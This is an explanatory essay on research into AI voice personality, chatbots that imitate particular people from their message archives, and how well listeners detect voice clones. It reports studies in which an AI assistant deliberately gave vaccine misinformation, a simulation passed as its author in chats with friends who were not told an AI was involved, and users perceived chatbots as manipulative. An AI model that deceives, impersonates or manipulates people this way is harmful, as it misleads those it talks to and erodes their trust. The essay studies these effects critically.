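People quickly form an impression of a speaker's personality from their voice. In 2014, Phil McAleer, Alexander Todorov and Pascal Belin played 320 listeners recordings of 64 strangers saying "hello", each less than a second long. Each listener rated the voices on one of ten traits, such as trustworthiness or dominance. The listeners largely agreed with each other, and two dimensions summed up most of their ratings: how likeable and trustworthy a voice sounded, and how dominant.

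Listeners can agree about a speaker's personality and still be wrong. *Do voices carry valid information about a speaker's personality?* notes that most research has studied the personality people hear in a voice rather than the speaker's actual personality. The study compared speakers' measured pitch with their traits. According to the University of Göttingen's *What does your voice say about you?*, people with lower voices were more dominant and extraverted.

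A synthetic voice has no speaker with a real personality for listeners to misjudge, so designers only need to know which cues listeners use. These may differ from the cues real extraverts give. Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee, for example, gave their extraverted computer voice a higher pitch than their introverted one, the reverse of the Göttingen result, and listeners still recognised it as extraverted.

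### Nass and Lee's two voices

For the two experiments in *Does Computer-Synthesized Speech Manifest Personality?* (2001), Nass and Lee made an extraverted and an introverted voice with the same kind of software, changing four settings. The extraverted voice spoke at 216 words a minute and the introverted one at 184. The extraverted voice was also louder, with an average pitch of 140 hertz instead of 84, almost nine semitones higher, and a pitch range of 40 hertz instead of 16. Because all four settings changed together, the experiments can't show which of them listeners relied on.

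In the first experiment, introverts and extraverts visited a bookselling website where one of the voices read out reviews of five books. They recognised the personality Nass and Lee had intended for each voice, although the voices were obviously computer-generated. Both groups liked the voice better when it matched their own personality, and also thought more highly of the reviews and the reviewer.

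The listeners' opinion of the reviewer is the oddest of these results, since they had no reason to think the reviewer had chosen the voice. Schroeder and Epley's listeners made a similar mistake when they credited a script's author with the liveliness of the actor who read it.

In the second experiment, Nass and Lee varied both the voice and the wording of item descriptions on an auction website. Extraverted descriptions used stronger and more confident language. Participants again preferred a voice whose personality resembled their own. They also preferred a voice that suited the words, so a loud, fast voice did worse reading cautious sentences than bold ones.

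### Whether human traits fit machines

Extraversion is one of the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe people. The others are openness to new experiences, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood. Psychologists arrived at these five by using factor analysis to group the adjectives people use about each other, and the adjectives they use about machines may not fall into the same groups.

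Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*, repeated this process for voice assistants. They asked 135 people for adjectives describing an assistant, had 30 others talk to Siri, Alexa and the Google Assistant and describe each one, and searched 30,000 app reviews. They added a standard list of 339 adjectives for people, then removed slang, synonyms and unclear words until 349 were left. 744 people in the United States then rated how typical each word was of an assistant they had used, usually the one they used most.

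The ratings fell into ten groups instead of five. Four describe what an assistant is like to deal with: approachable (gentle, easy-going), social-entertaining (humorous, playful), social-inclined (agreeable, willing) and social-assisting (pragmatic, diplomatic). Three describe faults, which Völkel and colleagues call confrontational, dysfunctional and unstable. The others are serviceable (informative, capable), self-conscious (assertive, proud) and artificial (synthetic, robotic). Extraversion is not among the ten, although "chatty" and "enthusiastic" appear under social-entertaining.

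The survey is good evidence that the Big Five leave out things users notice, because no human trait covers sounding robotic, but it is weaker evidence for these particular ten dimensions. The Big Five describe differences among a great many people, whereas this survey covered only three assistants, and everyone who rated Alexa rated much the same assistant. The ten dimensions must mostly reflect differences among users. For example, "abusive", "negligent" and "clunky" all belong to the confrontational dimension, perhaps because annoyed users agree with all three.

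In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) combined human and machine traits in a newer model. They began with seven dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, humour, honesty, artificiality and usefulness as a service. They tested these dimensions in three experiments with text chatbots and a total of 395 people. In the first, a chatbot recommended films with different kinds of humour. The second had too few participants to show which ratings went together. In the third, a chatbot helped people spot fraudulent emails while sounding either more or less like a machine.

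Five dimensions appeared in both the first and third experiments: agreeableness, service orientation, humour, artificiality and Machiavellianism. The researchers had not expected the last, which covers manipulating and controlling the user. Extraversion did not appear as a separate dimension in either experiment. Dregger and colleagues suggest that sociability and assertiveness, two of its main parts, don't suit a machine because it usually waits for people to come to it and they don't want it to have its own agenda.

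Nass and Lee's listeners, however, easily heard extraversion. The results must differ partly because Dregger and colleagues' chatbots had no voice, so they could not be loud or fast. Dregger and colleagues also deliberately varied the chatbots' humour and artificiality but not their extraversion, and factor analysis is unlikely to find a trait on which the chatbots barely differ. The two results are compatible, because Nass and Lee showed that people can tell a very extraverted voice from a very introverted one, not that they would sort assistants this way unprompted.

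The Big Five did badly in a more direct test, in which the 135 people in the third experiment also described the chatbot on a 30-item Big Five questionnaire. Their answers to items about the same trait hardly agreed. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, extraversion scored 0.25 and openness, the most reliable trait, only 0.53. This can easily happen when a trait doesn't apply. The questionnaire has items about being outgoing and about tending to be quiet, and a user may reasonably say that a chatbot for checking emails is neither.

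The new questionnaire was much more reliable, with scores from 0.74 to 0.93. The comparison is somewhat biased in its favor, because Dregger and colleagues calculated its scores after the factor analysis had shown which items belonged together, while the Big Five items had to stay in their original groups. But that can't explain a Big Five score as low as 0.25. A personality test written for people is probably a poor way to find out how users see an assistant.

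### Whether people prefer an assistant like themselves

Other studies have both supported and contradicted Nass and Lee's finding that people prefer a similar voice. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Braun and colleagues in which drivers liked and trusted a car's assistant more when its personality matched theirs. But Isbister and Nass found in 2000 that people preferred an on-screen character whose personality was the opposite of their own. That result also came from Nass's group, so a difference between laboratories is unlikely to explain why it conflicts with Nass and Lee's.

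Researchers at Penn State and the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) ran the largest voice study discussed here. In *Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth*, Snyder, Mendu and colleagues (2023) gave 401 people an assistant with a more or less extraverted voice. According to NJIT, one group got a random voice and another chose from five. A third group also got a random voice but believed that the assistant suited their personality. The extraverted voices were higher, faster and louder, much like Nass and Lee's.

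In Snyder and colleagues' study, most people preferred the extraverted voices. Extraverts liked being matched with one, while introverts had no particular preference. This may be only a partial failure to repeat Nass and Lee's result. Suppose everyone somewhat prefers a lively voice, and also prefers a voice similar to their own personality by about the same amount. Both preferences would lead extraverts to favour the lively voice, but they would cancel out for introverts. The results are therefore consistent with a matching effect combined with a general preference for lively voices.

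The participants then asked the assistant questions about COVID-19 vaccines, and it answered with misinformation. The researchers expected people to believe a similar voice more readily. Instead, 41 of the 108 unvaccinated participants, or 38 percent, said afterwards that they would get vaccinated. Sundar, a co-author, suggests that people listen more carefully to a voice like their own, and so notice the attempt to persuade them.

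That explanation needs much better evidence. The 38 percent includes people whose assistant did not resemble them, so it doesn't measure the effect of similarity. NJIT reports that 25 of the 41 who changed their minds had heard a similar voice. If about half of all 108 participants heard one, as random assignment would suggest, then roughly 46 percent changed their minds after hearing a similar voice and 30 percent after hearing a different one. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in thirteen. Saying that one will get vaccinated is also easier than doing it. The researchers rightly want the study repeated before anybody applies the result.

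### Personality in text, and what "Vibe Check" measured

Language models let researchers vary personality in a live conversation. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) had 150 Americans plan a day trip to New York with a text chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They made three versions of the chatbot, with all five traits set to low, medium or high, and used emotional stability in place of neuroticism. Fifty people talked to each version for up to ten minutes.

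People liked the medium version best. It scored higher than the low version on all six measures, including trust, enjoyment and how human it seemed, but it scored clearly higher than the high version only on intelligence and likeability. One participant called the high version "exhausting" and compared it to a teenage cheerleader, while others found the low version flat. Because all five traits changed together, nobody can tell whether people objected to too much extraversion, too much agreeableness or the combination.

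Rahman and Desai also calculated how closely each user's personality matched the chatbot's. They treated each personality as a point with five coordinates, one for each trait, and measured the straight-line distance between the user's point and the chatbot's. They divided this by the greatest possible distance and subtracted the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1 and a complete mismatch scores 0. Better-matched users tended to give higher ratings on every measure, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30.

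Most of this is probably not an effect of matching. The coordinates run from 1 to 5, and the medium chatbot scores 3 on each. A person with the sample's average scores would match it at 0.80, the high version at 0.62 and the low version at 0.34. The medium version was therefore the closest match for most people, and it was also the best liked. People may have liked it for being moderate, whatever their own personality. When Rahman and Desai accounted for which version each person had used, the link with matching mostly disappeared. Matching then explained an additional 2.5 percent of the variation in trust, which was barely statistically significant.

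Another difficulty with the score is that it relies on the traits the researchers gave the chatbot, which they checked by having GPT-4o fill in personality questionnaires. Dregger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Contreras in which language models' answers about themselves were consistent but generally did not predict how human observers saw their behaviour. A user may have seen the "high" chatbot as very eager without noticing whether it was conscientious.

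### How much task, voice and measure explain

*Vibe Check* and Nass and Lee's experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different things. Nass and Lee changed the sound of a voice and kept the words the same, while Rahman and Desai changed the words. An extraverted written style often means longer replies and more exclamation marks, which someone with ten minutes to plan a trip has good reason to find tiresome, even if they are extraverted. A lively voice reading a book review doesn't burden the listener this way, and a fast one saves time.

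The measures differ as well. Nass and Lee compared listeners only on extraversion, the trait they had built into the voice. A five-trait score can hide a match on extraversion among mismatches on the other four traits. Using such a score also assumes that people want an assistant to share *all* their traits, which seems unlikely for a disorganised person who needs help with a calendar.

These differences don't explain everything. Rahman and Desai cite two studies that both used text assistants but got different results. Shumanov and Johnson found in 2021 that customers were more engaged, and more willing to buy, when a service chatbot matched their extraversion. Spagnolli and colleagues found in 2025 that matching a health assistant's personality to its users' brought no significant benefit. People may want different things from a service chatbot and a health assistant, but nobody has tested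 that explanation by giving the same people both tasks.

A person's personality may also be a poor guide to what they want from an assistant. Völkel, Kempf and Hussmann (2020), in *Personalised Chats with Voice Assistants*, asked 26 people to write an ideal car assistant's side of several conversations, and the results varied widely. When the driver asked for the nearest McDonald's yet again, ten people had the assistant question the choice on health grounds. On a four-hour drive alone, nine had it ask whether the driver wanted to chat, but two wanted it to stay quiet.

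The writers' own traits hardly predicted any of this. Only one of the fifteen correlations between traits and preferences was statistically significant: people more open to experience were less likely to have the assistant volunteer an opinion. Testing fifteen correlations produces at least one such result by chance about half the time. With 26 people, Völkel and colleagues could only have detected fairly strong links, but their study suggests asking users what they want as a simple alternative to matching.

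People plausibly prefer a voice as extraverted as they are, and the evidence for this is better for extraverts than for introverts. The evidence that they prefer a voice matching their whole personality is poor. A company that has to choose one voice for everybody would do well to make it moderately lively and let users change it.

### Setting a personality today

Designers now set an assistant's personality mostly through a prompt, the written instructions a language model receives before the conversation. In a method Dregger and colleagues describe, the designer names a trait ("you are extroverted"), adds adjectives such as "talkative" and "energetic", and has the model expand these into a short description of such a person. The model then follows that description when it talks to users.

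Adjectives alone may not change the wording much, so Rahman and Desai pair each description with instructions about style, such as tone, pace and punctuation. Another method, personality infusion, separates a reply's content from its style. Dregger and colleagues adapted this method for their fraudulent emails and gave the model a sample message for each version. The most machine-like sample stated, in German, that a human had been detected and an answer was being calculated. The least machine-like one included a hello, a question about how things were going and a smiley.

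Making a chatbot unpleasant or robotic is easier than improving on the model's ordinary manner. On a five-point scale of how machine-like the chatbot seemed, users rated the robotic version 4.06 and the same model without personality instructions 2.88. The friendly version scored 2.30, not significantly different from the ordinary model. In the film experiment, sarcastic humour lowered satisfaction, but good-natured humour did not raise it above the level of a chatbot with no instructions to joke.

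A spoken assistant also needs a voice and a way of speaking, which are often separate settings that the user may control. Siri's sliders for pace and expressivity correspond closely to speed and pitch range, two of the four settings that Nass and Lee used. A user who moves both sliders to the right gets a voice close to Nass and Lee's extraverted one, but the words still come from an assistant Apple designed to be helpful and brief.

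Nass and Lee's second experiment suggests that people will like and trust a voice less when its personality doesn't match its words. But the experiment used short descriptions on an auction site, and users who chose the voice may not mind the mismatch. In Snyder and colleagues' study, participants who chose the assistant's voice found the assistant more credible when they heard it as similar to themselves. The mismatch is likely to be worse when nobody chose it, such as when a prompt produces a cheerful joke and the speech software reads it in a grave tone.

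A personality can also clash with the situation. In *Behavior-Adaptive Conversational Agents*, Rahman and Desai (2026) give the example of a fitness assistant that acts as a coach, which is a sensible role, but overwhelms the user with enthusiasm. They propose that an assistant choose its role and the strength of its personality before every turn. It might be brief and serious for a medical reminder, and warm and encouraging for someone trying to keep up an exercise routine.

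They have not yet tested the whole proposal, but they cite some evidence for changing roles. In a 2025 study by Desai and colleagues, a voice assistant acted as a genie for commands, the *Star Trek* computer for information and a search engine when something went wrong. Users enjoyed it more than an assistant with a single persona and trusted it about as much. Those changes followed a pattern that users could learn. An assistant that changed its manner at every turn, for reasons users could not see, might suit each moment better and still seem to have no personality, since people ascribe a trait to a speaker only when the behaviour recurs.

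## What it takes to imitate one person's way of talking in text

A designer who tells a model to be talkative and energetic gets a type of person, because two adjectives, or even five trait scores, don't describe anyone well enough for their friends to recognise them. A simulation of an individual is a system built to talk as one particular real person, the target, would. It has to reproduce the target's conversational style, meaning their habitual word choice, phrasing, timing, humour and way of reacting. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI YOU Town* that real people are also difficult to simulate because their preferences and behaviour change over the years, while a fictional character's traits stay mostly fixed.

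People who text a lot leave a large record of how they talk, and there are two positions on how well a model could imitate them from it. The first is that a model should be able to learn one person's way of talking from enough of their messages, just as language models learned to write like people in general from a large amount of text by many people.

According to the second position, these systems copy surface habits like emojis and slang but miss how the person reacts. Messages record what someone wrote but rarely why, and two people who both write "lol" may respond very differently to an insult. If the first position is right, a simulation's faults should shrink as the archive grows. Under the second, a simulation could sound more and more like its target and still agree with things the target would dispute.

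### Retrieval and fine-tuning

Retrieval adds material to the language model's prompt without changing the model itself. Software cuts the message archive into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. When a new message arrives, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the prompt. If a friend asks about moving to a big city, the prompt includes what the target once wrote about cities.

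To fine-tune a model, researchers turn the archive into thousands of examples, each consisting of a conversation up to some point and the reply the target sent. Training then adjusts the model to make those replies more probable. Most of the studies below use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it trains only a small set of added numbers and leaves the original ones unchanged. A fine-tuned model can follow the target's habit of never using capital letters without an instruction in the prompt, but it may not reproduce the target's opinion of cities.

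In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with retrieval on more than 72,000 messages from one volunteer's private chats over about ten years. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, and retrieval helped most with questions about opinions and preferences. When asked about films, the fine-tuned model gave a short reply that sounded like the volunteer, while the model with retrieval named *The Lord of the Rings* but in less individual phrasing. Systems that combined both methods did best. This makes sense, because a person's habits of phrasing recur across many messages, while an opinion may appear only once in ten years and has to be looked up.

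Plain retrieval also often brought back disjointed or outdated memories when Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) tried it in *IMPersona*. So they had a language model summarise each conversation as a memory, merge related memories, and then merge those into broad themes, such as several years of taking part in quiz competitions. During a chat, a second program picks the relevant themes and then looks up the details within them.

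### The system in the Personal Imitation Game

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a simulation that uses retrieval, without fine-tuning, to imitate the paper's lead author. He consented to the imitation, but the 2,949 other people in his archive did not.

He supplied four kinds of material. The first was an archive of 434,085 messages from six services, including Facebook Messenger, iMessage and Tinder, sent between 2013 and 2024. He had written 39 percent of them. He also took a 120-question test of the Big Five traits, and the researchers turned his scores into adjectives. A style profile described his writing habits, such as the Indonesian slang "ok2", which the model had treated as a typing error until the profile explained it. He also spent an hour writing a 2,400-word autobiography, because people rarely mention basic facts about themselves when chatting with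 those who already know them.

Before each reply, the software used the current chat to find the 50 most similar passages in the archive. These passages took up about 25,000 of the prompt's 31,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). The rest held the conversation so far, the traits, the style profile, the autobiography, and instructions to stay on topic and avoid made-up facts and repetition. The instructions did not mention a game or a rival. To look human, the software waited at least ten seconds before answering and then typed at 40 words a minute.

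The model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have long superseded. Wellyanto and colleagues destroyed the processed messages and the search index when the study ended, so nobody can rerun the same system with a better model.

Their early prototypes raise a problem for the first position. A version that retrieved only WhatsApp messages, which were mostly to family, was polite and reserved. A version that used only Tinder messages was aggressively flirty. Both were presumably faithful to their sources, so the archive held several ways of talking. More family messages would not have taught the system how he talks to friends. The final version combined messages from all six services.

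### How well friends recognise each other

The game is a variant of the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator chats by text for up to ten minutes with two players who use aliases. One is the target, who talks naturally, and the other is an impersonator who tries to pass as the target. The interrogator then says which is which, so random guessing succeeds half the time.

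An interrogator who could ask "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would win at once. The researchers therefore set topics, such as how to save a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and disqualified anyone who asked unrelated personal questions.

The first games involved only people, in ten groups of three who knew each other well. Interrogators identified the target in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57 percent, which is not distinguishable from guessing. They were overconfident, and even those who guessed wrong reported an average confidence of 72 percent. In a closer group, both the interrogator and the impersonator know the target better, and closeness had no clear effect on accuracy. The closest group got all three rounds wrong, while the next two closest got all of theirs right.

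This baseline limits what we can learn about a machine from the game. If friends can hardly tell each other apart while discussing an elephant, a simulation that is hard to tell from the real person has met a low standard. The set topics make the rounds comparable, but they remove much of what friends would normally use to recognize each other.

### Seven of ten and seven of twenty

For the second study, the researchers recruited twenty of the lead author's friends and colleagues, all men, who had known him between two and thirteen years. They came in pairs and did not know an AI was involved. In the first round, one friend impersonated the author while the simulation took the author's place, and the other friend had to pick the real one. In 7 of the 10 pairs, he picked the simulation.

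The second round involved only people, to keep up the deception. In the third, each of the twenty friends chatted with both the author and the simulation. Thirteen picked the author and seven picked the simulation.

There were too few rounds to conclude that the simulation was a better likeness than a friend's impression or a worse one than the man himself. A p-value is the probability that guessing alone would produce a result at least this lopsided. Ten guesses can come out in 1,024 equally likely ways, and 176 of them (17.2 percent) have seven or more picks for the simulation. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives p = 0.34. The same calculation for 13 of 20 gives p = 0.26. To meet the usual standard of p below 0.05, the simulation would have needed to win at least 9 of the 10 rounds, and the author at least 15 of the 20.

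The results also don't show that friends can't tell the simulation from the author. The 95 percent interval for how often friends would pick the simulation over him runs from 18 to 57 percent, so they might usually identify the real author, or they might pick the simulation slightly more often than him.

A study large enough to settle this is easy to plan. Suppose friends can really pick out the author 65 percent of the time, and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The standard formula for the number of rounds is

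n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.65 − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 standard and the 0.84 to the 80 percent chance. The numerator is 1.38, and dividing it by 0.15 and squaring the result gives about 85 rounds. With 20 rounds, the chance of detecting such an ability is only about 25 percent. The formula also requires independent rounds, so the test needs 85 different friends, not 20 friends playing four times each. Even then, the result would apply only to the one person being imitated, and other people may be easier or harder to imitate.

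The drop from 70 percent against friends to 35 percent against the author is uncertain too. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight even if all thirty rounds were independent, and they were not, because the same people played in more than one round. By the third round, every friend had already read the simulation's messages, and half had spent a round impersonating the author. The author was also answering two chats at once, which may have made him sound less like himself. Wellyanto and colleagues reasonably treat the ordering as a hypothesis for a larger study.

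### The faults that friends noticed

The interviews after the games are more informative than the scores. The researchers held them before revealing that one player had been an AI, and even when asked directly, only 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it. The complaints were therefore mostly that the player didn't sound like the person being imitated, rather than that it sounded like a machine.

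Several comments were about habits that the simulation overdid. One friend mentioned "the overuse of emojis", and another kept seeing a laughing emoji and a sweat emoji in a row. "Yo bruh" appeared three times in the same format. The author usually writes "let's gooooo" at the end of a conversation, but the simulation used it far too early. Six friends noticed repetition, and one described a message that answered everything at once, like a closing summary.

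Friends also complained about how the simulation reacted. One called it incompetent, got no response, and said the author "would've pushed back". Another said the author would have been more proactive. One friend recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The simulation was given the same exchange but did not take up the subject.

These faults fit the second position well. The emojis and phrases were the author's own, but their number and timing were wrong, and the missing pushback is the kind of fault that position predicts. The prompt may have contributed to the lack of pushback, since an instruction to stay on topic discourages argument, but it can't explain the repetition, which occurred despite an instruction against it.

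These faults don't refute the first position. The author had written about 169,000 messages, but the model was given only 50 retrieved passages at a time. Those passages could show that he uses a laughing emoji, but not easily how often, because they were chosen for their subject and not as a fair sample of his writing. A model trained on the whole archive has a better chance of learning such frequencies, so fine-tuning is a fairer test of whether a model can imitate someone given enough of their messages.

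### Friends and strangers as judges

*IMPersona* tested this by having 114 people chat by text for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. The models imitated twelve people in all. The best imitator, a small fine-tuned Llama model with the layered memory, passed as the real person in 44 percent of chats. The best prompted model, a 2024 version of Claude, passed in 25 percent.

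Participants mistook people they knew for an AI in 29 percent of chats. A simulation's score should therefore be compared with the real people's pass rate of 71 percent rather than 100 percent.

Ratings rose steadily with the amount of training data, as the first position predicts, and 500 examples were enough to match the prompted Claude. But the prompted models had only one sample of the target's chats to imitate, between 15 and 38 messages long, so the gap between 44 and 25 percent reflects both the method and how much of the target's writing each model was given. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models given a few writing samples could partly imitate ordinary people's news writing and emails, but struggled with informal blogs and forums, which are closer to chats between friends.

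The memory contributed less than the headline result suggests. Without it, the fine-tuned model passed in 42 percent of chats, and the difference from the version with memory is within the margin of error. On a seven-point scale of how human the partner seemed, memory raised the rating from 3.50 to 4.17 when the topic was personal, such as a favourite holiday. On general topics, such as pineapple on pizza, the rating was slightly lower with memory, and the models sometimes inserted remembered details where they didn't belong. Fine-tuned models also changed the subject abruptly, probably because real messages often refer to events outside the chat.

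Participants identified the simulations most reliably by asking about the present, such as where the person was or what they had thought of a recent Super Bowl halftime show. These questions have little to do with style or temperament, so even a perfect copy of someone's way of talking would fail them, because it has no current experiences to describe.

The 44 percent in this study is not comparable to the 35 percent in the Personal Imitation Game. *IMPersona* participants judged one partner at a time and could accept every one as genuine. Interrogators in the game had the real author in the same chat and had to reject one of the two, which makes it much harder for a good but imperfect imitation to pass.

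Guo and colleagues tested how much it matters whether the judge knows the person being imitated. Judges saw a volunteer's real answer to a question mixed with five simulated ones, and ranked all six by how likely each was to be the real one. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers who had read a short profile. The friends put the real answer first more often than any simulated one. The strangers instead preferred the answers of a model with memory but no fine-tuning, one of the kinds of system the friends found least convincing.

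One question was whether the volunteer preferred big cities or the slower life of small ones, and the volunteer chose big cities for the people one meets there. The model the strangers liked also leaned towards big cities, but added that it sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town. A stranger may well take the more balanced answer for the more human one, while a friend would know that the volunteer doesn't talk like that. The main weakness is that only twelve judges made these comparisons, all of them about one person. The paper's very small p-values are calculated as if every comparison were independent, so they are little help in predicting whether the results would hold for other judges or other targets.

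*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for the first position. The researchers rewarded a model during training whenever a second model, given the user's earlier messages, could not easily tell its reply from the user's real one. Strangers then read a user's history and chose between a real and a simulated reply. They picked the simulated reply 57 percent of the time for chats with AI assistants and 50 percent of the time for Reddit comments.

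A perfect copy would score 50 percent. A score of 57 percent suggests that the simulation matched the judges' idea of the user slightly better than the user did, perhaps because real people are sometimes out of character. The judges also knew the user only through the same sort of history as the model had, so they could not notice the absence of anything that the history left out, as a friend could.

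### Opinions and reactions

Friends recognise a person from all their traits together, so their judgments of an imitation can't show which part failed. Other studies measure opinions and reactions more directly.

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) state the second position most clearly in *HumanLM*. They found that models fine-tuned to reproduce users' replies copied the users' tone well but often took the opposite side of the argument. In their method, the model infers the user's likely beliefs, goals, values, emotion, stance and manner of communicating before it writes. During training, a second model scores these guesses against the user's real reply. The method scored 16 percent higher on average than the best other method, but only about 13 out of 100 for matching the content of real replies.

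They also asked 111 people to answer a Reddit post and then compare their own answer with three simulated ones. The new method's answer was the closest for 41 percent of them, against 31 and 28 percent for the other two methods. Neither of those used a model fine-tuned to copy replies, so the trial supports the new method but doesn't test the complaint about copying. That complaint also covers only models fine-tuned on many users together. In most of the datasets, the model's only information about an individual was a profile based on at most 20 earlier replies. A model with one person's complete archive might take the wrong side less often.

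*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models using prompts without any fine-tuning. The models did best on word choice and consistent opinions, and worst on tone and on remembering personal details. Given the lack of fine-tuning, these results agree quite well with those of Guo and colleagues, though at first they appear to show the reverse. A model that reads someone's past messages can repeat their opinions, while tone seems to need training.

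Du and colleagues also show that recognising a person's reply is easier than writing one. GPT-5 picked the target's real reply out of four in 71 percent of cases. When it wrote the reply, a judging model preferred it to three decoys in 48 percent of cases. In a sample of 50 social media items, GPT-5 chose correctly 60 percent of the time, and a majority vote of three people was correct 66 percent of the time. The difference is three items, too few to say that people are better at recognising the real reply.

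Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the largest test of opinions. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then asked both the person and the simulation new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. The average correlation between a simulation's answers and its target's was 0.20, so the simulations captured about 4 percent (0.20 squared) of the differences between people.

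Their model was 75 percent accurate, compared with 73 percent for a model that knew nothing about the person and 63 percent for random answers. A model that knew only demographic facts, such as age and income, did as well as one with all 500 answers. The full set did help rank people relative to each other, raising the correlation from 0.15 to 0.20. Changing the model or its settings never raised the correlation above 0.23.

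Peng and colleagues think the underlying model biases every simulation towards the answers it gives by default. The simulations' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they imitated, and they varied less than people's answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes. The same bias could explain why the simulated author did not push back, since a model trained to be an agreeable assistant has to behave very differently to imitate a combative friend. But these simulations never saw a message their targets had written, and nobody judged how they talked. Survey answers were a poor basis for predicting other survey answers, with a correlation of 0.20, but the study did not test how well ten years of chats would work.

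Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, come closest to measuring reactions. They used recorded video calls between strangers who rated afterwards how much they liked each other. They built simulations of 710 of these people, each from the person's *other* calls. They then had the simulations of each pair talk and asked each simulation how much it liked its partner. Those ratings correlated at 0.28 with how much the real pair had liked each other. The correlation was 0.32 when the same model read a transcript of the real call, so the simulated conversations contained most of the information the model could use.

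The simulations were much worse at reacting as their targets had. They rated their partners about 4.4 out of 7, while people gave 6.0. They in effect identified which of the two had liked the other more in 53 or 54 percent of pairs, about the same as guessing. When Ye and colleagues gave a simulation its target's average past rating, it stayed close to that number instead of weighing it against the conversation. The model was far newer than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its age is not a good explanation for these results.

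Ye and colleagues also tried to make the simulations sound more like their targets, by fine-tuning them on recorded speech and by steering, which shifts a model's internal activity towards one person's pattern. With both methods together, the correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.09. Their conclusion that a simulation doesn't need to sound like the person is too strong, because these simulations largely failed to sound like their targets. The fine-tuned ones repeated whole sentences in about 70 percent of calls, which the real speakers never did. The effect of a good vocal or written likeness therefore remains unknown.

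### What each test measures

Style is the easiest part of an imitation to score and to overrate. Guo and colleagues found that simulations improve with up to about eight years of messages and then level off, but they measured this by how far the simulations' words overlapped with the volunteer's. The result shows that more messages bring the wording closer, and perhaps that the volunteer no longer writes as they did in very old ones. No friend judged whether the eighth year made the simulation more recognisable. *PersonaTwin* (Chen, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated and real answers to health questions by similarity of meaning, using lists of numbers like those in retrieval. Answers score well on this measure mostly by being on the same subject, so "I trust my doctor" can be rated as similar to "I don't trust my doctor".

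Surveys and multiple-choice tests measure opinions. A simulation can score well on them without sounding anything like its target, or text exactly as the target does despite scoring badly. The correlation of 0.20 is therefore compatible with the 44 percent pass rate in *IMPersona*.

Recognition by friends is the closest of the three to what people mean by a good imitation, but the result depends heavily on the rules. Friends who could ask about the present easily caught simulations, while friends who could only talk about a baby elephant could barely identify each other. Lin and colleagues also cite evidence that characters set by a prompt drift in tone and contradict themselves over long conversations, but these tests last only three or ten minutes and are unlikely to reveal such problems.

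Present evidence suggests that a large archive gives a simulation enough of someone's style to satisfy most strangers and sometimes people who know the person. The second position is right about current systems, because the faults the author's friends described and the poor judgments in Ye and colleagues' study both support it, despite very different methods. It is much less clear whether the position is right in principle. Nobody has trained a current model on one person's full archive and then had enough friends provoke both the person and the simulation with the same insult or bad news to see whether they can tell the reactions apart.

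## Whether a person's own voice makes the imitation pass as that person

In June 2022, Amazon showed a video of a boy asking Alexa whether his grandmother could finish reading him *The Wizard of Oz*. Alexa confirmed the request in its usual voice, then read from the book in his late grandmother's voice. Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, said the software needed less than a minute of recorded speech to make a voice clone, a synthetic voice that sounds like a particular real person.

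To pass as a particular person, a simulation that talks in that person's voice has to convince the listener that the voice is human, that it belongs to that person, and that the person would say those things. The friends who judged imitations by text message had only the words to go on. The boy could be sure that he was hearing his grandmother's voice and also know that it came from a loudspeaker. He had no reason to wonder whether she would say such things, because the voice was reading L. Frank Baum's words.

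### Is it a human voice?

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, cloned forty voices from about four minutes of speech each. Fifty listeners in Britain heard the clones mixed with recordings of the same forty people. They called 58 percent of the clones human and 62 percent of the real recordings, a gap that could easily be chance. A second experiment added forty voices that the software had invented. Listeners called 70 percent of the clones human, 72 percent of the real recordings and 39 percent of the invented voices.

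The real recordings were the same every time, but listeners called 81 percent of them human when the only other voices were invented ones. People evidently judge a voice against the others they have just heard, so none of these percentages is strong evidence about a single conversation.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, got a lower figure. Their 300 listeners recognised 60.8 percent of clones as AI, so they took about 39 percent for human. They also mistook about a third of the real voices for AI. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and background noise from all their recordings, including the human ones, which took away some signs of a real speaker. Barrington and colleagues kept these sounds, and some of their speakers spoke without a script. Only six clips were classified correctly by every listener. All six were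 real, and five were unscripted, with "um"s and mouth clicks.

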